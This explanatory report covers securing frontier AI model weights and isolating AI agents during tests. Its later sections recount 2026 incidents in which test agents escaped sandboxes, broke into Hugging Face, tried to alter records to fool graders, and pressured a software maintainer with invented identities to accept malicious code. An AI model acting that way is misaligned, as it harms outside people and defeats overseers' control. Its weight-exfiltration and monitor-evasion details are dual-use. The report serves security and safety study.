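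The draft also proposes simpler ways to reduce the data sent out. The enclave can remove a model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send out a broad plan for a less capable model to carry out. Transfers that are still too large have to go on encrypted drives. This moves some of the risk to the people who handle the drives, so the two-person rule matters even if the cap works perfectly.

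A strict cap on outgoing data would be much harder for a public AI service to work under. A cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 11 gigabytes out per day, and providers often handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic daily, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). An attacker controlling a provider's server could hide parts of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. To catch this, the paper proposes that a trusted computer run the same prompt again with the same random seed, which should produce nearly the same tokens. Small numerical differences between the two runs still let an attacker hide some data. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the paper estimates that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden data, which would stretch the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

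That estimate depends on turning the check into a reliable alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that goes off at the first token the 2025 method rates dangerous. It missed attackers who did not know the random seed and went off on nearly all innocent traffic. The 2025 method left the alarm rule to operators, so this result counts against one way of using it. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many responses, and typically caught the same attackers within 6 to 14 responses.

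Attackers who did know the seed could sometimes leak a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 responses without detection. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that monitoring can slow the theft of weights but cannot stop small secrets from leaking. A bandwidth cap cannot stop these small leaks either.

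### RAND's site for running finished models

The SL5 draft adds security to the kind of site a developer needs for research, while RAND's secure inference data center includes only what is necessary to run a trained model. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young describe a similar approach in their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses the owner cannot accept and only then considers threats. They mapped the steps needed to run an AI data center, cut as many as possible, specified what the remaining parts must and must not do, and repeated the process.

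They came to think of the data center as a factory. Work can arrive in batches and wait, the software does not change, and the site has no ordinary networking. The equipment is custom-made, few physical items go in, and few people work there. Each choice makes the site less convenient but removes something an attacker could use. For example, with no remote maintenance, nobody can steal a maintenance password and log in from abroad.

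RAND's design divides the site into partitions joined by data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a detector at the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. A request can enter through one diode and the answer can leave through another. If attackers take over the machine that receives requests, they can send hostile data further in, but they cannot bring anything out through the same connection. A diode controls only the direction of the data, so the whole model could still leave through an outgoing diode that has no rate limit.

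Diodes also rule out most ordinary internet protocols, which require the receiver to keep confirming that data has arrived. The partitions therefore need special protocols for exchanging messages, and RAND wants these formally verified, meaning proven to do only what their specifications allow. Unlike ordinary testing, a proof can cover every possible message, but it still depends on the specification being right and the hardware behaving as the engineers assumed. RAND calls its approach "concept-to-circuit" because it runs from the site's purpose down to its electronics.

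Fixed software makes such proofs practical, since a proof applies only to the version that the engineers checked. It also prevents attackers from getting in through software updates. But if somebody finds a flaw, the operators have to either keep running the flawed version or shut down while engineers prepare and verify a new one.

These restrictions determine what each site could do in an emergency.

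| Task | Site following the SL5 draft | RAND's secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Run a finished model | Yes, within the outbound cap | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Train a new model | Yes, though probably in one building | No |
| Fine-tune a model to find hidden abilities | Yes, with signed code | Poorly, because the site is built for running models |
| Change test software often | Slowly in the enclave, faster outside it | Poorly |
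| Run agents with tools | Yes, in confined environments behind the air gap | Only with tools that the designers included |
| Run agents that need the live internet | No | No |

RAND recommends its design for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. The site would suit a finished model that people need to secure but still use, perhaps to help defenders find the software flaws it could exploit. It would frustrate testers looking for the limits of a new model's abilities, because they often need to fine-tune the model and improve its tools as they learn more, and fixed software makes both difficult. The site could therefore hold a dangerous model well before testers could study it there as thoroughly as they would like.

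### Could anyone build such a site now?

In 2025 Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. RAND now says inference sites of this kind "can be implemented today using proven technologies", while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

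Most of the apparent disagreement is about scope, and all three positions could be correct. Nevo's claim was about full use of a model, while RAND's is about a site that somebody could build but that would severely limit how people used it. The Task Force's later date is for sites where a company can also train models and do research. Nevo proposed starting with small pilot sites that would run models but not do the main part of their training, partly to provide "emergency" protection for models whose importance became clear only after training. RAND's data center is close to that proposal, so building one would not refute Nevo's claim.

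Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial accelerators fall short of SL5 and that new security features take years to develop, whereas RAND calls its inference site SL5 and believes that existing technology is enough. Both can be right only if RAND's site makes up for the chips' weaknesses in other ways. This is plausible, because an accelerator's vulnerability to its own server matters less if nobody can load new software onto the server or get near it. But this argument fails if an attacker tampers with the server before delivery, so RAND's conclusion depends heavily on control of the supply chain.

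Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose site "has limited upside". The SL5 draft takes roughly that approach, although it strips down the Weight Enclaves. Comer and Young's criticism is persuasive for a site with a single job, because such a site can leave out functions it would otherwise have to protect. Research sites are harder to simplify, since researchers don't know in advance what software they will need. If the rules make research too slow, a developer will probably do the work elsewhere, with less protection.

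Nevo doubted that anyone would build a highly secure AI data center without support from the US government. RAND's claim about technology does not remove that doubt, because a company that could build such a site may still have no commercial reason to. A site that runs one finished model, slowly and with fixed software, would have few paying customers outside government.

The evidence for RAND's claim is also limited. Data diodes and formal verification have long records in other fields, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole combination protecting a frontier model. Attackers often get in where two components meet, and engineers can't learn much about those weaknesses until they assemble the system. Nevo suggests having US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders'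 credentials. If a site survived several of these exercises, there would be much better grounds for calling it SL5. RAND has good reasons to say that builders could start, but an emergency planner cannot yet count the design as available capacity.

### What remains unsolved

Accelerators are the main hardware problem. Under the draft, each chip would protect its own memory from the server around it, but in Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection depends partly on the server's main processor. Commercial designs are also not built to resist physical attacks. Even if all the code is signed, an attacker who controls the order of operations could combine individually harmless ones to leak data. To prevent this, chips could accept only approved sequences, or engineers could merge operations into larger blocks and verify each block. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether these methods are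 practical for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings. The methods should be easier to apply to running a finished model, which repeats much the same operations each time.

Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether even several encryption devices in series would protect a long-distance connection between sites against a state. Weight Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted drives. Training across several sites normally requires machines to exchange updates constantly, often every few seconds. The draft suggests exchanging drives once a day for reinforcement learning, but calls this speculative. If daily exchanges don't work, a developer would have to fit a whole training run into one building or accept weaker protection. A site that only runs models mostly avoids this problem.

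Private firms may also be unable to vet their staff well enough. Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to screen people outside the United States to the same standard, or how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. They think companies may need classified government contracts or new legislation. Nevo also suggests changing employment law and points to the US nuclear industry as a precedent. RAND's sparsely staffed site would leave fewer people to vet, but a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on recruiting them.

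Finally, physical signals such as radio waves, sound or changes in power use can carry information across an air gap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, surveys these leaks and possible defenses. It calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. At the same rate, the 2-trillion-parameter example would take about a century, or 15 years at 1.15 bits per parameter. Slow leaks are therefore tolerable for the weights but much worse for encryption keys, which could leak in a fraction of a second.

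The survey concludes that guarded facilities could probably keep leaks slow at a reasonable cost, but this conclusion only partly applies to theft. The survey was a three-week study of how to enforce an AI treaty, in which the data center's owner is the suspect and loses if inspectors catch a single violation. A spy may be willing to risk detection, and a defender guarding a secret can lose everything in one successful attack. Shielding AI racks is also difficult because air, heavy power cables and many optical fibers must pass through the enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100-decibel protection or could use a weaker specification.

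## Can secure enclaves on shared hardware replace a dedicated facility?

A secure enclave does only part of what a dedicated facility does, and its protection depends heavily on the companies that make the chips. Running software in an enclave, known as confidential computing, appeals to emergency planners because a developer or tester can rent the equipment from a cloud provider, while a site like the one in the SL5 draft takes years to build.

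### How an enclave proves what it is running

The hardware root of trust is a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Software cannot read this key, but the chip can sign messages with it, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts up, the hardware also computes a short number, called a fingerprint, from the software it loads. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered even one character of that software.

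Encrypted memory keeps the server's owner from reading the enclave's data while the software runs. On the server's main processor, the enclave is a confidential virtual machine, a complete virtual computer with its own temporary encryption key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how circuits in the processor encrypt data as the virtual machine writes it to memory and decrypt it when it is read back. The owner's operating system still runs the server but can read only scrambled data. The accelerator's hardware instead blocks outside software from a protected region of its memory without encrypting the contents, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). Data traveling between the processor and the accelerator is encrypted.

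To produce an attestation, a chip signs the fingerprints of its software so that someone can check them remotely. An AI server needs one attestation from the processor and another from the accelerator. The owner of the weights stores them encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere. In the last step, key release, a key service compares the attestations with a list of approved software and sends the key only if they match.

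Suppose an outside evaluator wants to put a secret set of biology questions to an unreleased model on rented hardware. A request would go through these steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator read the test program and agree on its fingerprint. The program can load the model, ask the questions and report a score, but has no function for exporting either side's files.
2. The cloud provider starts the program in a confidential virtual machine with protected accelerators.
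3. Both parties ask for attestations and check that the chips are genuine and the program is the one they agreed on.
4. The developer releases the key to the weights, and the evaluator releases the key to the questions. Only this enclave can open either message.
5. The virtual machine decrypts a question and encrypts it again for the trip to the accelerator, which runs the model. The answer returns the same way.
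6. The program marks the answers and sends out the score. When the virtual machine shuts down, its temporary key disappears.

Both parties have to trust the chip makers and the test program, but not the cloud provider's software or administrators. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it works correctly, so if a bug makes the program write parts of the weights into its results, the attestation will still be valid.

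### What current chips support, and at what cost

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on its last three generations of AI accelerators, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Customers can already rent some of this equipment. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with Hopper chips. A trade report, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, names eleven other providers that are adopting the technology, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

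A frontier model is too large for one chip, so a secure enclave has to cover several chips working together, and the number it can cover has grown quickly. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list support for protecting a single Blackwell chip or a group of eight older Hopper chips (NVIDIA, 2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes models running on eight Blackwell chips in protected mode by June 2026.

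| NVIDIA hardware | Chips that can work together under protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1, or a group of 8 | Release notes from NVIDIA |
| Blackwell B200 | 1 in August 2025, 8 by June 2026 | The same notes, then tests by Asad and Grunseid |
| Blackwell B300 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Yin and Wang ran work on 1 and 2, and checked only the connections on 4 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, a full rack | Product description from NVIDIA |

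Eight chips are roughly enough to run a very large model. The 2-terabyte model from the previous section would fit on eight B300s, which have about 2.3 terabytes of usable memory in total, but with little room left for its working data. It would not fit on eight B200s, which have about 1.5 terabytes.

Using enclaves across more than one server is harder. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected mode blocks direct transfers between accelerators in different servers, so the data must pass through both servers' main processors. They did not measure the delay, but the encrypted channel there carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between two protected chips in the same server. Someone could therefore run a large model in enclaves today, or fine-tune a smaller one, but training a frontier model across thousands of these chips would be very slow.

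How much secure enclaves slow AI work depends mostly on software. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with protection on and off. With well-configured software, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its output speed on four chips and 3% on eight. Training models of just over 40 billion parameters took 11% to 13% longer in the best configurations. With standard software, a single chip lost 35% to 39% of its speed. Yin and Wang found losses of 13% to 27% on B300 chips.

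Both studies trace these losses to moving data. In Yin and Wang's tests, the protected chip did arithmetic at 99.8% of its normal speed, but transfers to and from the processor fell to about a fifth of their usual rate. Protected transfers also have to queue, while standard software is written to run many at once. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test.

Safety tests with short answers would slow down the most. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight chips, the slowdown was about 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. Even 14% would matter little in an emergency, since it would stretch ten days of testing to less than twelve.

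These figures don't measure whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclaves were secure and measured only the slowdown, and both pairs of researchers work at companies in the confidential computing business. Yin and Wang's main results also come from single runs. Still, two separate teams found the same cause of the slowdown, which is reassuring, and slow performance no longer looks like a good reason to reject enclaves for testing.

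### Where the protection stops

NVIDIA's protection depends on an enclave on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, so a serious flaw in either company's design could expose the model. To remove this dependence, Thiergart and colleagues propose blocking the server's access to the accelerator's memory before the accelerator decrypts anything, and restoring access only after it has encrypted the results. An attacker who had completely taken over the server would find only encrypted data. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted hardware, a promising approach.

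Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes research by the university's Daniel Genkin that revealed major hardware vulnerabilities in enclaves. It is safer to rely on the makers' narrower promise than on Asad and Grunseid's claim that enclaves keep out people with physical access.

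This exclusion is a problem for rented hardware because the owner, whom the enclave is supposed to keep out, has physical access to the servers. A developer could ask for cameras, locked cages and its own guards, but it would then be relying on the building's physical security again. The SL5 draft calls for chips that detect tampering and could respond by erasing their secrets. It also warns that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass all the chip's other protections.

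Yin and Wang found another gap, which affects only groups of chips. The cloud provider runs the software that decides which accelerators can exchange data, and the customer cannot get an attestation for that software or the routes it sets up. Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them, so a wrong route should not by itself reveal the weights. But frontier models need several chips, so a customer running one has to trust the provider's routing without being able to verify it.

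### Keeping secrets from both sides

An enclave is most valuable for evaluation because it can hide the weights from the tester and the tests from the developer. Developers have good reason to worry about handing out copies of the weights. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may train on them, perhaps by accident, and later scores will mean very little. Some questions may also contain dangerous or classified information. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's own servers, which protects the model's weights but exposes the questions.

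An enclave could also show which model the evaluator tested, if the program fingerprints the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version differs from the released one. They also mention that OpenAI assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Evaluators have to take the company's word for assurances like this, but they can check a fingerprint in an attestation.

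Two-sided secrecy is still far from routine for frontier models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access, meaning full access to a model's internal workings, on any closed model. They name enclaves among the tools that could make such access safe, but think these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. One difficulty they note, citing 2024 work by Trask and others, is that all parties have to be online at the same time. The speed measurements on Blackwell chips have since partly eased the concern about efficiency. Enclaves are still hard to operate because two organizations have to agree on a program, inspect it and manage their keys.

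An evaluator studying a model's internals needs to run its own code with access to the weights, and that code could also secretly send them out. The developer will want to read the code first, but doing so may reveal the test. Capping outgoing data would help, since a one-megabyte report could hold only one two-millionth of a 2-terabyte model, although it could still leak details of the model's design.

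Enclaves work best for fixed sets of questions, because the program can mark the answers and send out only a score. Experts who probe a model over several weeks have to read its answers and adjust their approach. They can do this through an encrypted connection to the enclave, but every change to the program gives it a new fingerprint and requires another round of approval.

### How much should an outside tester see?

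Charnock and colleagues argue for giving evaluators more access than they usually get. They propose three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

- **AL1** lets evaluators question the model before release, including a version without refusal training, and read its reasoning. They can also turn off its classifiers. They get at least 20 business days, although in practice some have had a week or less.
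- **AL2** adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.
- **AL3** adds the model's internal computations, further training toward a goal the evaluators choose, and detailed records of the training data and the company's own tests.

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" today and suits models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 is for the largest jumps in ability, when the release decision depends on the results, or for cases where privacy tools can reliably support it.

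Charnock and colleagues take leaks seriously but consider them unlikely. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and leaked notes on how to defeat its safeguards would help attackers. But evaluators can do much of their work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire and supervised reading rooms reduce the risk further. The researchers point out that other industries already use such measures for outside inspections. That comparison is fair for ordinary trade secrets, but few inspectors in those industries handle anything a foreign state would spend a billion dollars to steal.

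*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute, looks at the same problem from the security side. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the work. The paper rates how much each kind of access could contribute to each of several risks, including theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords.

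Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could tamper with the model directly. Asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results were among the least dangerous, but no kind of access was free of risk. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test increased almost every other risk, so they treat managing and revoking access as essential for every evaluation. They recommend enclaves against model theft and accidental exposure, but their table of countermeasures has no separate entry for tampering, the main danger of the access they rate riskiest.

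They don't define how much access is enough. They want developers, evaluators and governments to adopt common terms for levels of access and to agree on standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. Evaluators should ask only for what a test needs, and developers should make it technically difficult to take more. Both sides should also share information about incidents, so real cases can gradually replace expert opinion in the ratings.

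The ratings cover how access could harm the developer, but not what a tester would miss without it, so a company that used only this table would always have a reason to refuse access. Hurel and colleagues do not intend that, and say plainly that restricted access can prevent evaluators from finding risks. But because a developer paid for the work and the ratings are based largely on judgment, the ratings are better for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether to grant access. Charnock and colleagues give better guidance on that decision, while RUSI gives a fuller account of what can go wrong once access is granted.

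An enclave eases the trade-off between access and security because a tester can use the weights without holding a copy. RUSI's top level of access includes full access to the weights, and RUSI rates reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft. Much of that risk would disappear if the evaluator's program read the internals inside the enclave and only a small result left it.

### When a rented enclave is enough

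A rented enclave defends well against the cloud provider's other customers, criminals who break in over the network, and curious administrators who work remotely. It also protects the weights from an honest but careless evaluator. When these are the threats of concern and the model fits in one server, a developer could reasonably use an enclave to run fixed tests, let outside experts question the model, or give defenders access to it.

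Secure enclaves on shared hardware are not enough against a determined state, which could bribe a data center technician or tamper with the hardware before delivery. RAND lists protecting weights while in use among its measures for SL4, so enclaves belong in a defense against states, but only alongside many other measures. A model that such an attacker would badly want needs a guarded building, preferably with enclaves inside it. Large-scale training also needs a dedicated building, because the links between protected servers are too slow. Open-ended research on a model's internals would be easier there too, because researchers could revise their tools without another organization approving each version.

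In the first days of an emergency, a developer may not have a dedicated facility available. An enclave could then be a sensible stopgap for a finished model, if the software, keys and contracts were ready beforehand.

An enclave also doesn't limit an agent's actions, so the sandbox still has to contain them. Putting the sandbox in an enclave too could make an attack harder to detect, because it would hide the agent's actions from the cloud provider's staff, who might otherwise notice an attack starting on their machines.

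## How are AI agents isolated during tests, and did the isolation hold in 2026?

Isolation failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when models under test got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. Later that month, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people through an internet connection their testers had deliberately provided. Neither case involved an outside attacker, so enclaves and guarded buildings would have done little to prevent either.

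### How a testbed is built

Testers usually run an agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. A container isolates a group of programs on a shared computer. It starts quickly and uses little memory, but all containers on that computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and reaches the real hardware only through a thin layer of software, so an attacker has less code to exploit. Testers who need thousands of sandboxes at once can use micro virtual machines, stripped-down versions that start almost as fast as containers.

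Network controls determine what a sandbox can reach. They work best outside the sandbox, where an agent that has taken over its own machine still can't change them. Blocking all network access is safest, but it makes many tasks impossible because an agent may have to install software before it can start.

Testers usually compromise by giving sandboxes supporting services that limit their direct contact with the outside world. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes two such services in its research environment at the time. An internal store of software packages let sandboxes get software without contacting public sites. A web cache, available only for some work, passed on internet content under central rules. Each service like these has to accept requests from sandboxes, and it may have its own connection to the internet. If many sandboxes share a service, it can also link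 agents that the testers meant to keep apart.

For hacking tests, the cyber range sits inside this boundary. The agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works toward it over many steps, moving from one simulated machine to the next. A realistic range needs some of the flaws of a real network, such as old software, forgotten accounts and badly configured servers. People need time to build all of this.

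Monitoring can cover the network traffic, the machines, and the agent's transcript, which often includes a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The agent should not have access to the logs. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their own records to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors read.

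Testers also need a way to shut down an entire test. This can be hard because one test may run on many machines and use credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, that still work after the machines have stopped. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security website, recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly and emergency shutdowns that staff have tested in advance. The guidance is for higher-risk tests, in which agents can run code or use networks, or testers have weakened a model's safeguards. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to manage risk.

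### Why testers open the network

A hacking test should show what a model could do for a real attacker, who would have access to the whole internet. The more internet access testers give an agent, the more they learn, but the more damage the agent could do.

| Network access | What testers can measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Performance with everything a real attacker has | Actions reach real people and systems |
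| Approved sites only | Tasks that need a few known sites | An agent misuses an approved site |
| Stored copies of pages and software | Research and installation from a fixed selection | Flaws in the service that supplies the copies |
| No outside connection | Skill inside the range, with tools supplied beforehand | Flaws in the sandbox; results that understate the model's ability |

Testers may lose less than they fear by keeping agents offline. AISI gave its agents internet access in July to download the tools they needed, but testers could instead install a large collection of tools before a test begins. Some abilities are harder to measure offline. An offline agent can't look up a software flaw published that morning, and a test of whether it can deceive people over several days needs either volunteers or convincing simulated people.

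Testers also need harder ranges as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put models' average success on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A year later, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the hardest cyber range AISI had built. Once a model completes a range, testers know only that its ability is at least that high, and they can't use the range to compare it with a stronger model. They then have to build a harder one, which will probably contain more machines and software, and so more places where the isolation could fail.

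Making the tasks much harder brings a different problem, because agents may go out of bounds when a task seems impossible. ExploitGym, the test behind the OpenAI incident, has 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn software flaws into working attacks. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. These 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another when they went out of bounds. In some runs at AISI, the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope.

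Task difficulty doesn't explain every case, because some AISI agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. But testers learn little from a task that is too easy, and an impossible one gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a solution outside the task. Testers can have experts solve a task first to confirm that it is solvable, although this gets harder as models approach the experts' level.

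### OpenAI, May to July 2026

The ExploitGym runs measured the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, caused most of what followed. As testers usually do, the company ran the tests without the classifiers that protect its public products.

Each run had its own container, the sandboxes had no direct internet access, and agents working on separate tasks were supposed to have no contact with each other. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the supporting software and got past the network boundary.

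| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI notices agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity makes the package store crash; staff discover that an intruder has administrator control of it |
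| July 5–6 | OpenAI rebuilds the store and blocks the flaws it has found |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and run code on dozens of its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
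| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down work on the research model's family and locked its weights |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved copy from the same family |

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in, and none led to a lasting halt. The team that saw the unauthorized messages in May knew a large part of the explanation, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it competently, and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

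Detection was also slow. The alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and by then the victim had already found the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI had invested heavily in software that monitors models' chains of thought but was not running it on these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

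The quarantine of the research model is probably the closest public example of what an emergency planner would have to do. Only a few staff had used the model, and OpenAI controlled every computer that held it. Even so, locking the weights took four days from the alert, and finding the last running copy took another six. A complete list of copies, which RAND's scale requires from SL2 upward, would presumably have shortened the search. Staff moved the saved copies into restricted storage, deleted them from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys. They also stopped training and inference on models derived from the research model.

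OpenAI disclosed the incident only two days after the alert but gave few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure that followed and the company's promise to publish a technical report after finishing its review. The report came out on August 26, so for five weeks other testers knew that a sandbox had failed but not exactly which parts of their own to check.

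### AISI, July 25 to 28

One of those testers, AISI, had its own incident within days. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models over a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access, as is common in such tests. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

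In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful, not because a technical barrier prevented it.

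Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and overstepped in nine (21%). That rate is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI also can't tell how far the agents treated the people they contacted as part of the test.

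AISI's shutdown was much faster than OpenAI's. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the behavior had begun on July 25. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, and only its general security monitoring caught the behavior.

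OpenAI announced its incident on July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's own test, but AISI still left the internet open. Open access was the normal setting for this kind of test. AISI has since acknowledged that it considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic had a similar problem. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that its Claude models breached live systems during evaluations, and that the company paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for about a month.

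### What OpenAI and AISI rebuilt

Both organizations changed their tests as well as their sandboxes.

| Part of the testbed | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Virtual machines now required for high-risk or untrusted code | Already used virtual machines |
| Internet access | None for high-risk work, direct or indirect, apart from a controlled cache | Detailed controls within the ranges; staff must justify any access |
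| Monitoring | Automated reading of agents' reasoning and actions in tests of its stronger models | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test |
| Tasks | Training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken | Extra checks that each task has a solution within its scope |

Neither organization has moved all its testing offline, but both sets of rules make tests that need no internet the easiest to approve.

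OpenAI's main structural change is to put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, so that escaping through them is no longer easier than escaping through the sandbox itself.

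Several layers of isolation help a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has an independent 1 in 10 chance of getting through each of three layers. It would get through all three about once in 1,000 runs, so a test with 898 tasks, run once each, would have a 59% chance of at least one escape. To bring that chance down to 1%, each layer would have to hold in all but about 1 run in 45. If the same flaw then defeated two of the three layers together, the chance of an escape would rise to 36%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real failure rates, but sharing software, passwords or administrators between layers can let one flaw defeat several of them. Escapes are also more likely if agents can pass discoveries to one another.

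OpenAI has also changed the rules for stopping a test. Staff should hear about worrying behavior within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The June 27 alert was real, so under this rule staff would have had to stop the test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

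Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August. Some research was slowly restarting under the new controls, and other work needed further upgrades first. OpenAI is using its own models to attack the new environment and find weaknesses. This is a sensible way to find flaws as fast as agents do, though the next model may find flaws that these models can't.

### Nine weeks without the riskiest tests

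AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute had made the three changes it promised and could resume most of its evaluation work that week, after a halt of about nine weeks. Several AISI teams worked on the repairs with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI describes the result as a first phase.

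This is one of the few measured losses of testing capacity. AISI's usual timetable allows for one or two thorough investigations in nine weeks, done one after the other. The loss was probably larger, since the engineers who rebuilt the testbed could not do other work in the meantime.

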